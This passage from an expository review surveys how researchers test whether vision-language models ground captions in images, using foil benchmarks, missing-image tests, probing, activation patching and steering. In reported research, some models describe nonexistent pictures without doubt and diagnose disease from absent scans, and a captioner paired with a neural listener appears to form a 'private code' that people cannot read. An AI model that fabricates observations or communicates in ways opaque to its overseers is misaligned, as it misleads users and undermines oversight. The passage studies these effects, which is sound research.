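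A model that relied only on familiar wording would favour the same caption for both photographs, so it couldn't pass. A pass is good evidence against the word-pattern explanation for the relation being tested, but it doesn't rule out the annotator-predicting explanation, since an annotator would also distinguish the two scenes. Failure is harder to interpret because some Winoground photographs depend on small or blurred details. A model may fail because its image encoder lost those details, even if it can connect word order with a scene.

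ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, applied the idea on a much larger scale. It used one picture per item and made the foils by rearranging a true caption, for example turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP and similar models often did little better than chance on relations. They behaved as if a caption were an unordered bag of words.

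However, a reader can reject a caption about grass eating a horse without seeing the photograph. In 2023, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues showed that text-only models could beat vision-language models on ARO and several similar tests, because many foils were implausible or ungrammatical. To build a replacement, SugarCrepe, they used a language model to write fluent, sensible foils, then filtered the items so that wording alone gave little advantage to either caption. A high score on ARO is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the picture, though a low score is more informative because the model failed even when the wording favoured the true caption.

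### When people fail too

*CV-Probes* (Benova, Gregor and Gatt, 2024) tests models on verbs that depend on more than posture. One photograph shows a woman begging in the street with a cup, and another shows a woman who isn't begging but is also sitting in the street with a cup. "A woman sits in the street with a cup in her hand" is true of both, but "A woman begs for money in the street" is true only of the first. The models judged each pairing of image and caption separately. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for captions simplified to subject, verb and object.

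| Judge | "Begs" with the begging photograph (true) | "Begs" with the sitting photograph (false) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 96.6 | 12.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.0 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 94.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| People | 98.3 | 79.5 |

("Begs" stands for all 27 verbs of this kind, including "pray", "hitchhike" and "interrogate".)

FLAVA, an earlier vision-language model, accepts nearly every caption, so its 96.6 per cent in the first column doesn't show that it recognises begging. BLIP-2 has the opposite bias. It scores very well on false captions but also rejects more than half the true ones, so either column alone would be misleading.

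In the last row, people wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false captions, almost exactly the same rate as GPT-4o. Perhaps some of those captions weren't clearly false, since whether somebody with a cup is begging is partly a matter of interpretation. An error that people make equally often is poor evidence that a model's words lack meaning. It would be more revealing to know whether GPT-4o and the people were wrong about the same photographs. Shared errors would fit the explanation that GPT-4o predicts annotators' answers, but they would also fit ambiguous scenes.

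### Pictures that contradict expectation

Ordinary photographs mostly match what people expect, so a model with a strong language prior can do well on them. To measure the prior directly, researchers use pictures for which the usual answer is wrong. VLind-Bench, a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues, uses images that contradict common knowledge, but first checks whether the model has the relevant knowledge and can recognise the objects in the picture. If a model can't recognise the object, its wrong answer shouldn't count as evidence of a language prior. Even with these checks, Lee and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested relied heavily on the prior.

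FREAK, a newer test, includes images of a rolling pin with one handle, glasses with one arm and a rickshaw with three tyres. *Evidence-RL* (2026) reports scores for several open models: 9.5 per cent for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, 12.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 12.8 for InternVL3.5-8B and 28.9 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. In the examples the paper describes, the weaker models usually gave the normal number, such as two handles for the rolling pin. This pattern is more informative than the low scores, because a model that merely saw badly should sometimes answer "none" or "three", while a model that follows its prior should keep answering "two". However, a few chosen examples can't establish how common the pattern is.

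A model may process an edited or artificial picture badly for reasons unrelated to language, for example because its training data contained no five-legged dogs. The edit may also leave blurred edges or odd shadows that change the caption by themselves. One control is to use the same tool to remove something irrelevant, such as a cushion. If "dog" then disappears from the caption, the model is reacting to the editing.

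Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, avoided the problem by looking for conflicts between wording and picture in existing images. They gave models a caption with a gap, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The wording suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. If $\hat{w}$ is the word that the model prefers without the picture and $w$ is the correct word, the strength of the language prior is

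$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w})}{P(\hat{w}) + P(w)}$$

with both probabilities taken from the text alone. If the model gives "volleyball" 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02 without the picture, $p_{\text{ling}}$ is about 0.97. Over 2,839 items, a stronger prior went with more errors in all five models, which had between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

Fang and colleagues also tried to find out why the models failed. They looked at items for which the text alone led to a wrong word, and compared cases where the picture corrected the error with cases where the error remained. For each item they put three kinds of question to the model: whether soccer was being played, who was playing what, and whether a false pairing held, such as women playing volleyball. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google:

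| Question | Error remained | Picture corrected the error |
|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 92.9% correct | 98.7% correct |
| Are the women playing soccer? | 87.5% correct | 94.4% correct |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | 16.1% correct | 59.8% correct |

The model usually detected the soccer, so it wasn't just missing the relevant part of the picture. But it also tended to answer "yes" when asked whether the women were playing volleyball, which they weren't. The correct answer is always "yes" for the first two kinds of question and "no" for the third, so a bias towards "yes" could produce much of this pattern. But a constant bias would affect both columns, so it doesn't easily explain why they differ so much in the third row. More likely, the model often detects both sports without reliably connecting each to the right players.

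When a model answered all the questions correctly, it still filled the gap with the wrong word about 2 to 10 per cent of the time. These errors were more common in all five models when the prior was very strong, but the samples are small. One model, for example, completed 42 out of 43 sentences correctly when the prior was weaker and 89 out of 99 when it was very strong. Fang and colleagues also found cases in which a slight rewording changed the completion, for example when a woman held a mushroom "in front of" a girl instead of "up to her". They selected these cases to show that the effect exists, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs.

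In these cases, the model has information about the scene that it doesn't use in its caption. Word patterns may then explain the caption without being all that the model has learned. Fang and colleagues also report that larger models more often override a misleading prior, so a simple conflict like the one on the beach may soon be too easy to reveal reliance on the prior.

### Pictures that nobody supplied

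Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models about pictures without attaching any. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described details of the missing picture, without expressing any doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions like those commonly used in benchmarks, the rate for most models was between 90 and 100 per cent. The descriptions included number plates and expiry dates. When repeatedly asked to diagnose patients from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro mostly diagnosed disease.

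Four of the models also kept, on average, 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding when the pictures or videos were removed. So most of a model's score on such a test can come from something other than the picture or video.

Some of it may come from contamination, where test questions and answers get into the training data. Just mentioning the test's name raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they had already learned something about it. But models can also do well without contamination. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model of three billion parameters on the public questions and answers from a large set about chest X-rays, with the images removed. The model had been released a year before the question set. On the questions held back for testing, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10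 per cent on average. The wording of the questions must have contained strong clues to the answers.

The usual way to check whether a question can be answered from its text alone is to tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this underestimates how well models can do without the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of 30 categories when it was given the question without the picture and not told that anything was missing than when it was told and asked to guess. Questions that a model fails in a guessing test may therefore still be answerable from text.

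They therefore removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the picture. Only about a quarter of the questions remained. The results for GPT-5.1, now with the pictures, differ greatly between two of the tests:

| Test | Questions left | All questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% | 15.4% |

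The MMMU-Pro result is strong evidence that the model uses pictures, because it got two-thirds of the remaining questions right with them after getting all of those questions wrong without them. This counts against concluding from the invented X-rays that such models ignore their images. Asadi and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

On MicroVQA, the model scored lower than random guessing would on questions with five options. This can happen because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and a model that still follows the wording when it has the picture will keep choosing that answer. Some of the remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have faulty answer keys, so the language prior may not be the only reason for the low score.

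Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that a model can answer a question about a missing picture in two ways. It may choose a likely answer from the text, or it may form internal states like those a real picture would cause and answer from those. If asked "What colour is the dog's collar?" without a photograph, the model might go straight to "red", or it might first form a state like the one a photograph of a dog with a red collar would cause. They haven't yet tested this hypothesis by changing the states.

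In the experiments, a response was suspected of relying on the text despite the picture if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it will also catch cases where the model did use the image. A model may guess without the photograph that a dog's collar is red, then give the same answer with the photograph because it shows a red collar. Telling these cases apart would take a photograph of the same dog in a blue collar.

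*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests a model under three conditions: with the right picture, with a blank one, and with a different real picture of the same kind. After training, the model stopped describing things in blank pictures. It still invented some descriptions when given the wrong real picture, and it began declining to answer some questions about the right one. It may have learned to recognise a blank more readily than to check whether a picture supports an answer. The result also shows that inventing a picture is partly a habit that training can change, so a model that fails to decline may still track the scene when there is one.

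### Removing one region

Blanking the whole picture can show that a model needs the picture, but not which part. It might write "dog" because of the dog, or because of the bowl beside the sofa. *Evidence-RL* measures dependence on a particular region. It replaces the model's internal vectors for that region with the average of neighbouring ones, and compares the probability of the answer $y$ to a question $q$ before and after:

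$$s(\Omega) = \log p(y \mid I, q) - \log p(y \mid I_{\setminus \Omega}, q)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the region and $I_{\setminus \Omega}$ is the image without it. Damaging any part of a picture may lower the probability a little, so the method does the same to other regions of equal size. If their drops have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the final measure is

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s(\Omega) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

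where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. Then $s(\Omega)$ is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the other regions give an average drop of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, $m$ is about 0.91, close to its maximum of 1. If removing the dog matters no more than removing a piece of wall, $m$ is about zero.

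The regions came from the boxes that COCO's annotators drew around objects. On average, $m$ was 0.268 for the relevant object's box and 0.015 for a random object's box, so the measure depends on which part of the picture is missing, not just on whether the picture is damaged. But the relevant box gave a higher $m$ than a random one only 64 per cent of the time, which makes a single result unreliable. The box may not contain what the question is about, or the model may have used something else to answer.

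*Evidence-RL* also uses the measure as part of a training reward. In one example, two attempts at counting a car's wheels both gave the correct answer, four. One relied on cars normally having two wheels at the front and two at the back, while the other counted one at the front, two at the back and a spare. The first received a reward of 0.11 and the second 0.78, although a reward based only on correct answers would have been the same for both. This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on FREAK from 12.2 to 26.4 per cent, but Qwen3-VL-8B's only from 28.9 to 31.2, so both models still fail on most of the odd objects.

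The training can also stop the model from answering questions that need only common knowledge, which shows how hard it is to define the right behaviour. One science question asks for the mass of a cement truck and comes with a blank picture. The untrained model correctly chose 20 tons, but the trained model answered that it couldn't tell from the image. The truck question requires common knowledge, but relying on it is a mistake when the question is about this particular rolling pin.

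A high value of $m$ is good evidence that an answer doesn't come only from wording or from the surroundings, but it doesn't show that the answer is true. If a model calls a coyote a "dog", removing the coyote should still lower the probability of "dog", because the animal caused the mistake. A high value is also consistent with the model predicting what annotators would say, since annotators look at the animal too. A low value can mislead when the picture contains the same evidence twice. With two dogs on the sofa, removing either one may change nothing, even though the caption depends on there being a dog.

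### Captions with a listener

If a caption describes its scene, a listener should be able to use it to find the picture. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022), in *Communication breakdown*, tested this with sets of ten nearly identical frames from a video. The listener received a caption and had to pick the frame it was written for. They compared human captions with captions from ClipCap, a model that connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model GPT-2.

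Over 1,872 sets, a listener based on CLIP chose the right frame 27.9 per cent of the time from ClipCap's captions but only 17.4 per cent from the human ones. Chance is 10 per cent. For the test with people, the researchers chose 1,044 sets so that the CLIP listener would succeed with ClipCap's captions on exactly half:

| Listener | Human captions | ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
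| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

With ClipCap's captions, people did barely better than guessing, which suggests that the captions were uninformative more than misleading. One was "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." Yet the CLIP listener could use such captions even to pick the right frame from three adjacent ones, succeeding 48.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance.

A simple version of the word-pattern explanation doesn't easily account for this. Adjacent frames would have nearly the same coarse summary, such as "person, bottle", so their captions shouldn't help anyone tell them apart. ClipCap's choice of words evidently depended on finer details of the picture, but the ordinary meaning of the words didn't convey those details to readers. ClipCap and the listener both use CLIP's image encoder, so a slight change in the picture may change the wording in a way that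 CLIP can partly reverse, as if the English words formed a private code. A reward based on whether another model can use a caption, as in CapRL, could in principle encourage such a code.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to ClipCap. The human writers saw all ten frames and picked out whatever was distinctive, such as a backpack that was hardly visible, while ClipCap received only the target. Its captions were also half as long. A person who saw a single frame might have written something equally useless for this game. The experiment shows that success with a neural listener doesn't prove that a caption informs people. It covers only one captioning model and one listener, both now old, so it leaves open whether current models have a similar code.

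### What a sentence leaves unsaid

A sentence can imply how something looks without describing it. For example, an eagle in the sky has its wings spread, while an eagle in a nest has them folded. In a standard psychology experiment, people read such a sentence, then see a picture of an eagle and decide whether the sentence mentioned one. They answer faster when the wings in the picture match the sentence. Some psychologists conclude that readers simulate the scene with the brain systems they use for seeing.

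Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted the experiment for models that turn pictures, sounds and sentences into comparable vectors. They checked whether the vector for a sentence was closer to the matching picture's vector than to the other picture's. Their main model, ImageBind, showed small effects for shape and colour, about 0.01 on a similarity scale, and none for orientation, apparent size or loudness.

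A second experiment tested whether ImageBind could detect orientation in the pictures. It compared them with explicit sentences such as "The nail was horizontal." ImageBind passed this test, but it failed to connect "He hammered the nail into the wall" with a horizontal nail. For size and loudness, it failed with both the explicit and the implicit sentences, which is a different problem.

GPT-2, which learned only from text, showed no effect for any feature when the researchers compared the implicit sentences with the explicit ones. This is some evidence that training with pictures changes how a model represents sentences. But GPT-2 is an old model, and the average of its final vectors may be a poor guide to what it could infer if prompted. ImageBind's success with shape also doesn't establish whether it tracks the scene or predicts what annotators would write. People who caption photographs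 of flying eagles often mention the sky, so a model could learn the connection from their captions.

People took about 47 milliseconds longer to respond when the picture didn't match the sentence. ImageBind's similarities predicted some of the variation in response times for shape, but the difference between matching and mismatching pictures remained after the researchers took those similarities into account. In a further experiment, ViLT, a model that processes pictures and words together in one network, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP did, despite being trained on far less data. How a model combines pictures and words may therefore matter, as well as how much data it is trained on. Psychologists still disagree over whether simulating the scene helps readers understand a sentence or is only a by-product of understanding it, and even a perfect fit between a model and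 human responses wouldn't settle that question.

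## Tests that change the model's internal states

Editing the dog out of a photograph can show that a caption depends on the dog, but not how the model produces the caption from the image. Each layer of a vision-language model computes a vector for every small patch of the image and every token of text. Researchers can read these vectors, overwrite them and run the rest of the network on the altered values.

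### Reading "dog" from the model

To make a probe for dogs, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand photographs, half of them with a dog, and saves the vector $h$ from the same place each time. She then fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$P(\text{dog} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the photographs with dogs and low for the others. If the probe also works on new photographs, $h$ carries information about dogs. Let $Z$ be the correct label, $H(Z)$ the uncertainty about it beforehand, and $L$ the probe's average cross-entropy loss. Then $h$ carries at least $H(Z) - L$ of information about $Z$. With dogs in half the photographs, $H(Z)$ is 0.69 nats, so a loss of 0.19 means at least 0.50 nats.

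This establishes only a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe detects. The pixels carry at least as much information about the dog as any vector computed from them, but the pixels alone don't produce a caption. The model could produce the word "dog" because of the bowl beside the sofa, without using the information about the dog in $h$. The probe may also have learned to detect something that usually comes with dogs, such as a lead.

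Even a successful probe can mean little without a baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how well CLIP encodes colours and spatial relations. On the paper's scale, a probe that received only word counts scored 0.332 for colour and 0.372 for spatial relations, while a probe on CLIP's twelfth layer scored 0.312 and 0.070. The layer did slightly worse than word counts on colour, though its score would look respectable without that baseline, and it had lost most of the spatial information that the word counts contained.

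### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what more we need before we can say that a model represents something. She proposes three conditions: a pattern of internal vectors must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the vectors must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers them as building blocks that many theories share, not as a complete theory. Each one suggests an experiment on the dog state:

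| Condition | Experiment | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe for "dog" and test it on new photographs | The probe identifies the dogs |
| Use | Remove the dog information from the vectors and leave the rest alone | "Dog" disappears from the caption and "sofa" stays |
| Possible misrepresentation | Find a cat in dim light that activates the dog state, then correct the state | The caption changes from "dog" to "cat" |

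Use is the hardest of these to test. We know every calculation that the later layers perform, but not how they extract anything as high-level as "dog" from a vector. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. If $g$ is a probe and $a$ an edit to the vector, the edit counts as removing the information only if

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, for example because it is linear and no bigger than necessary. In other words, the edit must leave all of these probes less certain. If a probe gives "dog" 0.95 before the edit and 0.5 after it, its uncertainty rises from 0.20 to 0.69 nats.

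The edit should also change nothing else, which is difficult because the same vector carries information about fur, posture and the sofa. If removing "dog" also removes "animal", we can't conclude from a worse caption that the model was using "dog" in particular.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these conditions are tied to a task, so a state might represent dogs when the model writes captions but not when it answers questions. This makes the conditions less general, but it is useful here because we want to know whether one state represents dogs in both tasks. The same paper drops the misrepresentation condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant for their four standards of belief. It seems worth keeping for captions, because without it we couldn't rule out that a state represents "dog or cat in dim light" rather than "dog".

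### How patching and steering work

Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another input. For the dog state it could go like this:

1. The researcher runs the model on a photograph of a dog on a sofa and saves the vectors at, say, layer 15.
2. She runs it on a photograph of a cat on the same sofa, with the same prompt, and records the probabilities of "dog" and "cat".
3. She runs the cat photograph again, but at layer 15 she overwrites some of its vectors with the saved ones. The later layers continue from there.
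4. She checks how far the probabilities have moved.

Steering adds a direction instead of replacing a state. If $C_{\text{dog}}$ is the average vector over many dog photographs and $C_{\text{cat}}$ the average over many cat photographs, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{dog}} - C_{\text{cat}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to one photograph, such as the colour of a cushion.

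A patch is informative only if it leaves most of the cat picture's vectors in place. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives only what the previous layer passes on. If the researcher overwrites every vector at layer 15 with those from the dog picture, nothing about the cat reaches the later layers, and the model writes whatever it would have written for the dog. This would happen whether or not the model had a dog state.

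### Flipping a square in Othello

Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is an example of a clean result. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, notes that there are far too many possible games to memorise, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the model still predicted legal moves in parts of the game not covered in its training.

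A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose it is black's turn, and an empty square, a white disc and a black disc are next to each other in a row. Black may play on the empty square, which traps the white disc. If a researcher edits the model's state so that it encodes the middle disc as black, that line no longer makes the move legal. Unless another line does, the model should stop predicting the move. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes editing experiments that had this kind of result.

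Early work on a model trained on Othello moves suggested that it encoded the board non-linearly, because researchers had looked for "black" and "white" squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model linearly encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. The direction that matches black on one turn matches white on the next, so no single direction represents "black" on every turn. Using the new labels, researchers could control the model's predictions just by adding and subtracting vectors. Similarly, a failed probe for "dog" in a vision-language model might mean only that the model categorizes animals differently.

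*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process in two steps, in which the model updates its state of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The case that the model represents the board is unusually strong because the rules of Othello determine exactly what should change after each edit to its internal state, and photographs have no such rules. Image captions can also contain mistakes, as when an annotator calls a coyote a dog, while random legal moves contain none.

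### When picture and expectation compete

When a picture contradicts common sense, researchers can trace two competing answers through the network. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of strange scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. Adding the picture lowered "moon" to 17 per cent and raised "sun" to 26 per cent. The model ranked the commonsense word above the one that fitted the picture in only 27 per cent of 436 such items, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 24 per cent of 432.

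Ortu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that determine whether the model gives the commonsense word or the one that matches the picture. An attention head is a small component that mixes information from different positions in the input, giving each position a weight. The researchers picked the 20 heads that most favoured the commonsense word and the 20 that most favoured the picture's. The picture-favouring heads put about 60 per cent of their weight on the image, against an average of 22 per cent for all heads. At the last position before the answer, the researchers multiplied the picture-favouring heads' weights on the image by $1 - \lambda$ and the commonsense-favouring heads' weights on the text by $1 + \lambda$.

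A positive $\lambda$ raised the share of commonsense answers from 27 to 74 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT and to 83 per cent in Gemma 3. A negative $\lambda$ lowered the LLaVA-NeXT figure to 16 per cent. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Weakening the picture-favouring heads did not change accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, but removing the picture reduced accuracy to chance. The model therefore has other ways of using a picture, and the picture-favouring heads matter mainly when the picture and expectation disagree.

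These results make it hard to classify a whole model as scene-tracking or word-pattern. One network has both tendencies, and changing 40 of its 1,024 heads changes which one dominates. But the edit only changes how much the model uses the picture. It doesn't isolate a state for "sun", so it can't show what such a state would be about.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked why a model answers "yellow" when the banana in the picture is blue. The model might have failed to encode the blue, or it might have encoded it and then followed its language prior. They tested ten models on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. Probes could read the colour early in every network, about equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 on average between correct and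 incorrect answers.

That is good evidence against blindness as the usual cause, but the evidence for what happens instead is weaker than the title suggests. Across seven of the models, the success rate correlated at 0.85 with the gap between the two colours' scores in the last layer. This correlation is close to true by definition, because a model outputs the word with the highest final score.

The patching experiment has a similar problem. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues saved the vectors from the model's run on a normal yellow banana and inserted them into its run on the blue one. When they replaced the vectors at every position of a chosen layer, between 60 and 84 per cent of answers flipped from the picture's colour to the usual one. We should expect this, because the patch replaced the layer's entire state. No answers flipped the other way, since the inserted vectors always came from a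 normally coloured object.

Replacing only the vectors at the picture's positions had nearly the same effect as replacing the vectors at every position in most models, though in Qwen2-VL it had only 70 per cent of the effect. Replacing only the vectors at the text positions flipped at most 2 per cent of answers, and replacing only the vector at the last position flipped at most 1 per cent. The colour is therefore still spread across the picture's positions at that layer.

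All these patches turn right answers into wrong ones. Showing that the model had the colour but failed to use it would require correcting wrong answers. The researchers tried this in three models by adding the average difference between wrongly and normally coloured pictures, either directly or through selected features. The best result was in InternVL2, whose accuracy on 293 test items rose from 83.6 to 87.4 per cent. The change corrected 14 answers and spoiled three, leaving about 34 of the 48 original errors. The added difference was an average over objects of many colours, so it couldn't supply "blue" in particular. Adding the difference between blue and yellow bananas would be a closer test.

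### The best description and the most effective edit

In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the direction that best describes a change inside a model can differ from the best one to edit. They gave four models a screenshot and asked where something was on it, with four possible answers. Some prompts also contained an outdated sentence that named the wrong place. The study calls this sentence the "prior", so the term does not refer to a habit learned in training. When the sentence made a model lose a correct answer, 69 to 99 per cent of the new answers were the place it named.

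For each example, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state with an irrelevant sentence from its state with the outdated one. They then looked for a few directions that most of these differences shared. In new examples, 32 directions out of 4,096 captured 50 to 64 per cent of the change, measured by squared length. As a control, they shuffled the pairs before subtracting, so that the two states came from different screenshots. The directions found this way captured only 38 to 51 per cent.

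The matched directions were therefore the better description. To test their effect, Gong and colleagues used 16 directions to remove part of the change in 66 cases where the outdated sentence had misled a model. The matched directions restored the correct answer in 60 cases and the shuffled ones in 59. They then split each shuffled edit into the part that lay along the matched directions and the part at right angles to them. At equal size, the part along the matched directions restored 59 answers and the part at right angles restored 20.

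Most of the effect came from what the two sets of edits had in common, and the extra descriptive accuracy added almost nothing. Similarly, a direction that separates dog photographs from cat photographs almost perfectly may be no better for changing a caption than one that separates them less well. A successful edit also doesn't identify a unique dog state, since even the part at right angles repaired nearly a third of the errors.

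### Dividing one head between picture and text

An attention head can give the picture a lot of weight without the picture determining the word. The weights in a head must add up to one, so the picture's share can rise simply because the text has become less relevant. If the unscaled weights are 2 for the picture and 8 for the text, the picture's share is 20 per cent. If the text's weight drops to 2, the picture's share rises to 50 per cent, although its unscaled weight is still 2.

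Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, measure effects instead. A head's output is a sum over positions, so they can divide it exactly into a part from the picture's positions and a part from the text's. They then ask how the log-probability $\ell$ of the current word would change without each part:

$$\Delta^{\text{vis}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta^{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

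The numbers in brackets say whether the picture part and the text part are on (1) or off (0).

In the example of the invented fork beside a plate of broccoli, "fork" might have a probability of 0.6 with both parts of a head on, 0.75 without the picture part and 0.2 without the text part. Then $\Delta^{\text{vis}}$ is $\ln(0.6/0.75)$, or about −0.22, and $\Delta^{\text{txt}}$ is $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 1.10. The picture part lowers the probability of "fork", but the text part raises it by more. Cheng and colleagues treat this pattern as the sign of a hallucination. While the model generates text, they reduce the text part of the heads where it dominates most and leave the picture part unchanged. They estimate the effects from a single run because switching off every head in turn for each word would take far too long.

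They report fewer hallucination errors on five benchmarks, with limited effect on the models' other abilities. This is some evidence that familiar wording causes part of the errors. But the text part combines language prior with visual information, because vectors at text positions draw on the picture in earlier layers. The result for Qwen2-VL suggests that in some models these vectors hold a fair amount of visual information. Turning down the text part could therefore remove some of that information too.

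### Information that may not reach the answer

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied where a model's information about an object's position starts to influence its answer. Wang and Xu asked ten models which quarter of a picture contained a named object. Earlier research had found directions for position in the vectors for the object's name. Wang and Xu averaged these vectors for each quarter, added five times the difference between two quarters' averages, and counted how often the favoured answer switched to the target quarter. They then subtracted the rate of such switches under random edits of the same size.

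The edit had almost no effect in the first few layers, even though the earlier research had found the position encoded there. It took effect only in later layers. At layer 16, Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to the target 15.6 percentage points more often than with random edits, and at layer 12, Janus-Pro-7B did so 32.5 points more often. A probe can therefore detect information at a layer where changing that information has no visible effect on the answer.

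The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", it fell to almost nothing in eight of the ten models, but it returned in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object. This could mean that verbal reasoning disconnects the answer from the picture, but timing may explain part of the drop. A model just told to think step by step isn't about to write an answer letter, so its scores for the letters at that moment may mean little. The information had not disappeared. When Wang and Xu checked three models at the point where they did give the answer, the same edit raised the score of the target letter. It also lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that still answered reasonably well with step-by-step prompts.

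A test should include what the model finally writes, because an edit can shift next-word scores without changing the accuracy of the written answer. With the descriptive prompt, the edit switched Janus's favoured letter 40 percentage points more often than a random edit did, but accuracy didn't change at all when Janus wrote out its answer. When the prompt asked for the letter alone, edits towards the wrong quarter did lower accuracy in nine of the ten models, by 8 to 21 points.

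Some spatial errors occur because the model lacks spatial information, rather than because it fails to use it. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points to earlier stages, and argues that connecting the image encoder to the language model further degrades the spatial information. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* found little spatial information in CLIP to begin with. These findings are compatible with Wang and Xu's, because the question in that study requires the position of only one object. To caption a dog on a sofa, a model also has to relate the two objects correctly, and it might fail to do so even if it encodes both positions.

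### Putting a dog state into a cat picture

These experiments suggest a way to test the dog-on-the-sofa example. A researcher collects a few hundred pairs of photographs that differ only in that one shows a dog and the other a cat. She uses half of the pairs to find a dog state and a layer where changing it has an effect. She then patches that state into the model's runs on the cat pictures from the other half, leaving everything else unchanged.

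Then she tests three kinds of output: the caption, answers to questions about the picture, and inferences such as whether the animal might bark. Each question needs a fresh run with the patch but without the caption. Otherwise the word "dog" would already be in the text, and the model could work out the barking from that. The three explanations predict different results:

| Output after the patch | Scene-tracking | Annotator-predicting | Word-pattern |
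|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | "a dog lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" |
| "Is there a dog in the picture?" | Yes | Yes, because an annotator would agree | May stay "no" |
| "Might this animal bark?" | Yes | Yes, if the model also predicts what people would answer | Probably stays "no" |
| "What colour is the sofa?" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless another colour is more usual with dogs |

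The caption alone can't separate them, since all three allow for a state that leads to the word "dog". Suppose the patch changes the caption for 160 of 200 cat pictures and the answer about barking for 150. The model then uses the same state for both tasks, as we would expect if the state tracks the animal. If the patch changes 160 captions but only 12 answers, the state is probably a step towards writing one word. As a control, she should add random directions of the same size and check that they change hardly anything. She should also remove the dog state from the dog pictures to test whether the model normally depends on it, since patching it into the cat pictures shows only that it can produce the word.

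To separate scene-tracking from annotator-predicting, she needs photographs on which the animal and the annotators' word differ. Let $\bar{h}(\text{coyote, "dog"})$ be the average state for coyotes that annotators call "dog", and so on. Two directions then separate the animal from the word:

$$d_{\text{animal}} = \bar{h}(\text{dog, "dog"}) - \bar{h}(\text{coyote, "dog"})$$

$$d_{\text{word}} = \bar{h}(\text{coyote, "dog"}) - \bar{h}(\text{coyote, "coyote"})$$

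She then subtracts $d_{\text{animal}}$ from the state for a real dog. A scene-tracking model should now write "coyote", while an annotator-predicting model should still write "dog". Next she adds $d_{\text{word}}$ to the state for a coyote that annotators name correctly. The scene-tracking model should still write "coyote", while the annotator-predicting model should change to "dog".

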